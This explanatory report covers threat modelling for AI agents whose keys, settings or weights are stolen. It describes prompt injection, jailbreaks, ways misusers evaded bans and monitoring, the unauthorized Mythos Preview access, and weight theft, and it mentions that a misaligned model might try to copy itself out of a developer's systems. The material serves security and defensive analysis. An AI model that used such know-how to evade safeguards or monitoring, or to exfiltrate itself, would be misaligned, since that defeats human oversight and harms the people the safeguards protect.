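# Threat modelling for AI agents whose weights or configuration fall into an attacker's hands

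## The parts of a deployed agent and what an attacker can obtain

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as an email account or a database, so that it can carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent decides on a step, takes it, checks the result and revises its plan, repeating this until it has finished or has to ask a person for a decision. Businesses use agents to write software, file expense claims and answer customers.

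A deployed agent needs a model, instructions, permission to use certain tools, some record of earlier work, and keys to the services it acts on. These parts are in different places, usually split between the developer that trains the model and the deployer that configures and runs the agent. Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, what an intruder could obtain and what would follow. For an agent, the consequences depend heavily on which part the intruder has. Copied instructions reveal how the agent works, but an intruder with the keys can use the services directly, without the agent.

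### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical online shop, a support agent reads orders, sends email and grants refunds of up to 200 dollars. The shop keeps the agent's keys to the order database, mail service and payment provider in a configuration file on its server.

A customer writes to a shop's agent that a lamp arrived broken. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes about this customer and the new message into one text, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to look up the order, the harness checks the request against the permission settings, fetches the order with the database key, appends the result and sends everything to the model again. The next reply may contain a request for a 35-dollar refund, and the one after that a request to email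 the customer.

The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into payments. *MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents' memory, divides the work the same way. A host process drives the model and holds the long-term keys, and the tools that need guarding include financial transfers.

### The model and the software around it

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Any caution the developer trained into the model is also stored in the weights. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a model usually learns general patterns from a very large body of data first, and further training then curbs the outputs its developer does not want. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over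 the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness as the layer between a model's output and action in the world, which also keeps track of the task and restricts what the agent may do. Anthropic counts the instructions as part of the harness, whereas Liu treats it mainly as running software. Separating the software from the settings is useful because the software is often public. Many of the 13 agent systems Liu compares have open-source licences, so an attacker can download a similar harness. The harness still matters a good deal to what a model can do. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. An attacker who steals weights needs a harness to run them as an agent, but does not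 need to steal one.

### The configuration

What turns a general model into the shop's agent is its configuration: system prompt, tool definitions, skills, permission settings, memory and credentials.

The system prompt holds the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user's message. It can be short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents Ark, a small coding agent whose system prompt is a plain text file of 33 lines. Ark sends it to the model with every request.

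The programmer Simon Willison describes a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model. Its definition gives the model a name, a description and the inputs the function expects, such as an order number and an amount. A skill is a reusable file that teaches the agent a procedure, such as how to handle a claim for damaged goods. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally sees only a skill's name and short description, and that the harness loads the full text once the agent decides to use it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) finds three layers in a typical skill: a description for matching it to tasks, the instructions, and supporting material that may include executable scripts.

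Permission settings determine which requests the harness carries out. Anthropic's products let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic documents separate settings files for individual users, project teams and an organisation's administrators, with the administrators' rules overriding the rest. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves that approval in one of these files as a lasting rule.

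An agent's instructions do not set its permissions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines, gives the model a file named TOOLS.md on every turn, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that this file is only guidance and does not control which tools the agent can use. The shop's 200-dollar limit could be either an instruction in the system prompt or a check in the harness. The instruction is much weaker because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a customer's message can contain text that the model follows instead of the shop's rule. NIST traces many attacks to this shared channel.

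Memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, uses the term only for material that the agent itself writes or updates, and classes instruction files written by users as static configuration. Both enter the model's context. Storage differs with the kind of memory. Wang and colleagues describe OpenClaw agents that keep intermediate results in a fast temporary database, recent conversations in a small local one, and long-term knowledge in a database searchable by meaning.

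Credentials are keys, tokens or certificates that let their holder use a service in the owner's name. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalTool* that memory, reference documents and credentials often sit together in the device's file system, with the keys commonly in one small settings file. The shop's arrangement is therefore typical. Attackers also know about it well. *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists agents' configuration files as a target because they can expose system prompts, tool connections and credentials together.

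### Who holds what

Some safeguards operate outside the weights and settings files. Anthropic trains its models to recognise malicious instructions, which builds a defence into the weights, but it also monitors traffic to its service from its own servers. NIST discusses limits on the number of requests and detection of suspicious ones, which also work from outside the model. Where all these parts are located depends first on who runs the model.

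| Part | The developer hosts the model | The deployer runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer's servers; the deployer has no copy | Deployer's own or rented servers; the original is public |
| Harness | Deployer's server or a user's computer; the vendor's machines if it runs as a cloud service | Deployer's server or a user's computer |
| System prompt | Deployer's files; the text also reaches the developer with each request | Deployer's files |
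| Skills | Deployer's files, some of them from public marketplaces; loaded text reaches the developer | Deployer's files, some of them from public marketplaces |
| Tool definitions | Deployer's files; descriptions reach the developer, and other firms may run the tools | Deployer's files; other firms may run the tools |
| Permission settings | Files beside the harness, under the user's or deployer's control | Files beside the harness, under the user's or deployer's control |
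| Memory | Deployer's files and databases; retrieved entries reach the developer | Deployer's files and databases |
| Credentials | Deployer's configuration file, including a key to the developer's service | Deployer's configuration file, usually with no outside model key |
| Safeguards outside the model | Developer's monitoring and limits, plus the deployer's own checks | Only what the deployer sets up |

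The table's two columns differ mainly in the weights and the developer's monitoring. The deployer holds the configuration in both cases, so a break-in at the shop exposes much the same settings and keys whichever model the shop uses. If the shop uses a hosted model, an intruder on its server finds a key to the service but no weights. If it runs an open-weight model, the intruder finds weights that anyone could already download, so copying them gives the intruder nothing new unless the shop has trained the model further on its own data. An intruder who can write to the shop's disks could also alter the open-weight model that its agent runs on. Altering a hosted model would require breaking into the developer's systems or misusing a service for customised training.

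### What a threat model states

A threat model states what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what access they have, what they want, and what obstacles they face. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for designers of internet protocols, defines it more narrowly, as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have. It uses this description to identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes the exercise as asking what people are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job.

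The shop's assets include its money, its customers' order histories and the reputation of its email address. The attacker might be a customer who wants an undeserved refund, or a thief who searches servers for keys and has never heard of the shop. The 200-dollar limit restricts the customer, but whether it restricts the thief depends on where the shop enforces it.

A threat model can legitimately rule some attacks out of scope, as Rescorla and Korver's does. Their model of the internet lets the attacker control the network but assumes that the computers at either end are not compromised, because protection is extraordinarily difficult once one of them is. The most a designer can do then is limit the damage. Research on agents has largely made similar assumptions. *SafeHarness* (2026) considers an attacker who may compromise any external channel but cannot directly modify the weights or the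 harness code. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot write directly to memory or access prompts or weights, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the machine running the agent.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 66% concern the input side, which covers prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content the agent processes) and jailbreaks (messages that get a model past its restrictions). Only 4.7% deal with weaknesses in the agent's actions, such as misuse of tools. The review sorts papers by type of weakness rather than by what the attacker holds, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how much research starts from a theft. But testing a defence only against hostile messages doesn't show whether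 it works against an intruder who can read the agent's settings file.

### Five levels of access

The "what access" part of a threat model needs finer divisions than inside and outside. Five are enough for an agent.

| Level | What the attacker has | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The interface only | The customer chat |
| 1 | A copy of the settings | The system prompt, skills, tool definitions, permission rules and stored memory, to read |
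| 2 | Working credentials | The key to the payment provider, the mail service or the order database |
| 3 | Write access to settings, memory or weights | The ability to change the refund rules or add a false note about a customer |
| 4 | A copy of the weights | The model itself, on the attacker's own machines |

Level 0 includes people who never message the agent but plant text in an email or web page that it will read. NIST lists that ability separately, as resource control, but these attackers still hold no part of the agent. Levels 1 and 4 give an attacker read access, which allows copying, and level 3 gives write access to the running agent. Rescorla and Korver similarly divide network attacks into passive ones, which only read, and active ones, which write. Their example of an attacker who passively captures a password and then actively uses it to log in also fits level 2 well.

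These levels are kinds of access, and an attacker can reach a higher one without having those below it. A thief who takes a developer's weights has reached level 4 without learning the shop's system prompt or obtaining any of its keys. Write access does not require read access either, since an attacker may be able to add an entry to a memory store without seeing its other contents. The numbers also do not rank the damage. The shop would probably suffer more from the theft of its payment key than from a leak of the model it rents, while the model's developer would probably suffer more from the leak.

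Attackers can also move from one level to another. The shop keeps its keys in a configuration file, so an attacker who copies that file reaches levels 1 and 2 at once. Li and colleagues demonstrated a longer route in tests on 12 widely used harnesses. They got text from low-trust sources, such as web pages, into memory files and other places whose contents the agent trusts more or keeps for longer, which takes an attacker from level 0 to a form of level 3.

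Security researchers more often use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which only partly match the levels. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its ordinary interface reveals, a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of it, including the weights, and a grey-box attacker as one who falls somewhere between. Level 0 is normally black-box, and level 1 is grey-box. Level 4 is white-box for the model but may be black-box for the agent built on it. If the shop uses an open-weight model, any customer can download it and have this combination of access from the start.

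Levels 2 and 3 don't fit naturally on the scale, because it measures what an attacker knows, and these levels describe what an attacker can do. NIST lists attackers' capabilities separately, and one of them, control of the model's parameters, covers part of level 3. Nothing on the list corresponds to holding an agent's keys; NIST leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. The shop's payment key works even for a thief who doesn't know that an agent ever used it, and who is therefore about as black-box as an attacker can be.

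## How access to weights or settings differs from misuse through the interface

Interface misuse is harmful use of an agent through ordinary messages, such as a customer asking the shop's agent in the chat for an undeserved refund. The shop and the model's developer set up barriers to such requests, many of which work only because the requests pass through their servers. An attacker who holds the agent's keys, settings or weights can avoid part or all of that route.

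### The barriers an interface user meets

Someone using a model through its interface faces filters as well as the refusals trained into the weights. These filters are separate programs that check the text going into and out of the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes filters called classifiers, which look for harmful requests from users and evaluate replies from Anthropic's model, Claude, before or after delivery. A filter can therefore block a reply even when the model has not refused the request.

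Identity checks determine who can get an account and from where. For instance, Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries and blocks connections from them. Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can send in a given period.

A developer who logs requests can connect messages that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a weapons-engineering group in Yemen that split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others. Its investigators then found the operation and banned the accounts.

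A developer can also fix a weakness after an attack by retraining the model or adding a filter. Everyone who uses the hosted model, including attackers, then gets the changed version. Anthropic used what it learned from the Yemeni group and five similar cases to improve its safeguards, and launched new classifiers for traffic about weapons development and high-yield explosives.

### Which barriers remain at each level

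The table assumes that the shop rents a hosted model, so write access covers only the shop's settings and memory. Level 2 has two columns because a key to the developer's service lets an attacker use the model, while a key to a tool, such as the payment provider, lets them use only that tool.

| Barrier | 0: Interface only | 1: Copied settings | 2: Stolen model key | 2: Stolen tool key | 3: Write access to settings or memory | 4: Copied weights |
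|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain | Remain | Vanish | Weaken | Weaken |
| Input and output filters | Remain | Weaken | Weaken | Vanish | Weaken | Vanish |
| Identity checks | Remain | Remain | Vanish | Vanish | Vanish | Vanish |
| Rate limits | Remain | Remain | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken | Vanish |
| Logging | Remain | Remain | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken | Vanish |
| Account bans | Remain | Remain | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken | Vanish |
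| Later fixes by the developer | Remain | Remain | Remain | Vanish | Weaken | Vanish |

An attacker with only a copy of the settings still has to go through the interface, so almost all of its defences still apply. The filters may be weaker, though, because the copied files may contain the shop's own rules for blocking messages, and an attacker who has read those rules can word a request to avoid them.

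With a stolen model key, the attacker sends requests straight to the developer. The model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, and the developer's filters still run, but the shop's filters don't. The attacker also skips the identity check, because the shop passed it when it opened the account. Rate limits, logging and bans still apply, but to the shop instead of the attacker. The attacker's requests use up the shop's allowance and appear in the log under the shop's name, and a ban closes the shop's account.

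If an attacker steals a payment key, neither the model's refusals nor later improvements to the model will stop them from using it. The payment provider probably has its own limits and logs and can cancel the key, but it will mistake the attacker for the shop that owns the key.

Write access to the settings lets an intruder switch off whatever the shop enforces there, including the refund limit. The developer's filters and records are on other machines and keep working. Trained refusals weaken because whoever writes the system prompt controls the information the model has about its situation. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a China-based studio that ran dating apps with Claude posing as human users. The studio's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play product, nothing inside a single conversation revealed the fraud, and the model stayed in character in effectively all the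 exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio was the deployer and wrote its own prompt, but an intruder who could rewrite the shop's prompt would have the same influence. A later fix by the developer would not remove the rewritten prompt.

A model run from copied weights still refuses requests at first, but an attacker can remove this behaviour by further training the model or editing its weights. The other barriers are outside the weights, so none of them apply when a thief runs the model on private machines.

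### Visibility, revocation and borrowed authority

Stolen weights and stolen credentials differ in whether anyone can see the misuse, whether anyone can stop it, and whose authority and money the attacker is using. A defender needs to know all three to plan a response.

Every request made with a stolen API key goes through a service that can record it, although discovery may be delayed if the traffic looks like the owner's. If a thief instead runs stolen weights on their own computers, the developer receives no data from the model. The developer may detect the theft itself, for example through an unusual data transfer, but probably won't see what the thief does afterwards.

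An owner can end a thief's access by cancelling the stolen key, but only once someone notices the theft. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key to its service for roughly three weeks, in attacks on several other organisations. Stolen weights can't be cancelled this way. As Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a developer that has publicly released a model can't unrelease it, and the same is true once a thief has made copies. Settings fall in between, because the shop can't retrieve a copied system prompt but can rewrite the original and make the copy out of date.

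Keys also let whoever holds them act with the owner's authority. The shop's payment provider will pay out the shop's money to anyone who presents the right key. With a stolen model key, the attacker runs up a bill that the shop has to pay, a practice known as LLMjacking. Stolen weights give a thief no authority over anyone's accounts. A stolen copy of the shop's model could write a good refund request, but no payment provider would act on it. The thief also has to pay for the computing, and Rescorla notes that the most capable models need specialised hardware to run.

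A theft of keys is urgent but usually containable. After a theft of weights, defenders can do much less quickly, because most measures that could have helped had to be in place beforehand.

### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access for defensive work to named launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced.

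The break-in took little technical skill. Hart (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that one member of the group had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group guessed the online address of Mythos using information about Anthropic's other models, which had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data.

This was level 2 access. The group used a contractor's access to send requests to a model it never possessed, so Anthropic could still examine the traffic, cancel the contractor's access, move the model to another address or add new filters. The group seems to have understood this. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that members avoided cybersecurity requests and asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice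 them and shut them out. People who had stolen the weights would not have had that reason to hold back. The group's caution is about the best evidence in the case that a developer's ability to monitor and revoke access can restrain people who have already got in.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic is able to "log and track model use", yet a reporter uncovered the access before Anthropic did. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the intrusion reached beyond the vendor's environment, although The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a claim by Bloomberg's source that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. VKTR reported that the company had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access. The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of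 a vendor that held credentials. A developer that shares a restricted model with dozens of organisations depends on each of them to protect its credentials, and on its own monitoring to catch those that don't.

### What oversight of a hosted model allows

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and much of the research could equally lead to vaccines or medicines.

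In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about genetically altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and disguised their location to bypass Anthropic's regional blocks. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

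Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about avian influenza. All the messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

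Nobody can run a search like that on an open-weight model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* directly compares such models with the Anthropic cases, and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who says of open-weight models that "those safeguards are gone". CBS News also reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous information. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same without Moonshot finding out. A thief with a hosted model's weights is in the same position as a Kimi user, but may have a better model.

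The safeguards on hosted models also hinder legitimate users. After agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company used open-weight models to investigate because Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack.

The bans worked less well than the detection. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers kept reaching Claude through services with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of requests. The operator also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. In two of the other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and this was expert research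 on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't be the only safeguard and that it also needs to verify who its users are and retain some data.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. A developer can fix gaps in its logging this way only while requests still reach its servers.

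Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The totals are a poor measure of dangerous use because they cover violations of every kind, including the use of Claude from unsupported countries. However, they suggest that opening a new account is easy enough for a great many people to try it.

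### Rescorla's case that the barriers achieve little

Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the 2003 guidelines on threat models, thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Rescorla calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective". Users write requests in free-form text, which is hard to check against a policy, and a model may respond differently to the same request at different times. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, and Rescorla doubts that defenders will make jailbreaking hard in the near future, if ever. Rescorla also cites Moonshot's use of over 3 million exchanges with Claude to help train its own models. A large provider that monitors its traffic probably can't detect all such use, Rescorla argues, because the volume is too high. OpenAI, for example, handles more than 2 billion queries a day.

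Rescorla's argument rests mainly on the availability of open-weight models. If a hosted service manages to block someone, that person can download an open-weight model, run it without filters, and choose from many versions whose refusals other people have already removed. They must supply the computers and accept results slightly behind those of the best models. Rescorla would therefore concentrate on the later stages of an attack, for example by restricting the materials needed for chemical weapons or by securing critical software.

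Rescorla's argument is about misuse in general, but it also applies to theft. If capable attackers can already get what they want from hosted or public models, a thief who escapes the barriers gains something they could easily have got anyway. Anthropic's findings lend this some support. After it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from the campaign between May and July 2026.

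The best measurements of how much effort it takes to get past safeguards come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2025 AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. It also found that the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Protection was very uneven, and jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and Davies attributes the improvement to the work developers put into safeguards.

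Seven hours is only a working day for an expert, and the time needed may since have fallen, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that succeeds against the best-defended systems. Taken alone, these figures support Rescorla's view, but they measure only the search for a jailbreak. On a hosted service, the attacker also needs accounts that don't get banned during the search, and may have to start again when the developer fixes the vulnerability. With stolen weights, the attacker has to do the work only once and can practise in private for as long as it takes.

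The people Anthropic banned also behaved as though hosted models were worth a lot of trouble. They could have used open-weight models from the start, and some did use other models for requests that Claude refused. Yet they kept paying for relays, false identities and new accounts to get back to Claude. Presumably Claude gave them something that open-weight models did not, and a thief with the weights would get it without these workarounds.

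The loss of the barriers therefore matters more the further the stolen model is ahead of the public ones. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically lagged by about six months to a year, and cites measurements in which the latest are competitive on some tasks. If the stolen model is no better than these, Rescorla is probably right that a thief gains little. The argument is much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back because of its capabilities. It doesn't apply to stolen credentials, because an attacker can't get the shop's payment key by downloading an open-weight model.

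## How weights are stolen and what stops the theft

Most protection for weights has to be in place before a theft. The most detailed public study of this protection is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It covers only the copying of leading models' weights, not tampering with a model or misusing it through the interface.

RAND considers weights easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file. A model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and far more staff need to know it. But a developer can't keep the weights offline while the model is serving customers.

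### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the developer has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone built into a login product |
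| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on the target's outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from the hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device on the premises |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that has access to information |
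| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. It also included vectors that most commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. Some of the techniques are cheap, such as using a 180-dollar USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

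A developer that blocks most of these routes can still lose the weights through one of the others. Encrypting the main copy doesn't help if a researcher has left another copy on a less protected server.

### From feasibility scores to security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and existing access. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection needed against it and includes all the measures of the levels below. These security levels are unrelated to the five levels of access an attacker can have to an agent.

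| Class and level | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Access controls, multifactor login, basic encryption |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside reviews |
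| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
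| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, help from a state | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed the target had it. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score describes whichever member is best at that attack.

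RAND used these scores to assign protective measures to security levels. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the measures against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors first score above 1 at OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the levels in several rounds with the experts, because measures affect one another and a good defence needs a backup in case one layer fails.

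A low score can still mean a serious risk if the attacker tries often. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is about 64%. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

### What the interviews could establish

The 32 people RAND interviewed included 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six national security officials and six prominent figures from the security industry. They were well placed to say which attacks happen and which defences companies can tolerate. Their scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, are much less precise than they look. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave descriptions instead of numbers. RAND combined these answers into a rough centre of opinion and threw out claims that documented attacks contradicted.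 A developer can use the resulting scores to look for gaps in its threat model, but can't multiply them to get the probability of a theft.

The scores probably understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. States presumably also have methods that none of the interviewees had heard of.

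The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, spies, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Some thought SL3 protection would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others said such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

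The feasibility scores date from 2024, and those for weaker attackers may now be too low. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5, and warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. A model like Mythos Preview could give a lone OC2 hacker some of the skills that RAND assumed would require a larger team.

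### Known losses

Few cases of lost weights are public, and neither of the two best known required much hacking. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND counts these leaks as one known case, arguably two, of a model leaking irreversibly while it was among the most capable of its time.

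Both leaks came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders, so no security measure on the developer's own servers would have prevented them. The leaks fit several of RAND's vectors, including vendors with access and extra copies in less secure places, but they are weak evidence of how well a developer's main systems would resist a determined intruder.

In May 2026 attackers stole source code, rather than weights, from Mistral. No later theft of a leading model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and a developer may never notice.

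Source code can contain research ideas that make a model good, and a rival who has them can train a comparable model for less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas. It describes their value in terms of computing power, noting that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

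The study lists 44 attack vectors. Six apply only to the theft of ideas, including former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, and people looking over a researcher's shoulder. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the ideas are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. The experts in the study worried most about human sources, especially employees who accidentally reveal something. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

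### The SL5 Standard and the levels developers have reached

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary technology still had to be developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to specify the requirements. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from leading AI developers. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

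Under the draft, a developer does all work on its protected models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. The machines there run only code the developer has tested, approved and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. The draft lists that as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

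The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. It would not suit a model that an online shop rents over the internet. RAND also said that serving customers at SL5 would need further research. The draft adds that strong protection is needed because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems. It treats such a model as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to this threat to later versions.

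There is little public evidence of which levels developers have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers might already take the measures at the lower levels for protecting ideas, but they don't rate individual companies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security was aimed at most non-state attackers, but not at sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That goal is close to SL3, though SL3 also covers insiders. This is the company's own description, and an outside test would be much better evidence.

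### Copying a model's abilities through its interface

Distillation can copy a model without its weights leaving the developer's servers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines it as training a second model to replicate a first by using the first model's outputs. The copier sends the first model a very large number of requests and uses the replies as training examples. The resulting model has different weights from the original. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

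In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. The agencies say the six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say this began by late 2024 at the latest, and consider it likely that the Chinese government was aware of it.

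The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide users' details, and "transfer stations", grey-market relays that disguise where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also checked the quality of the replies to see whether the provider had begun to tamper with them.

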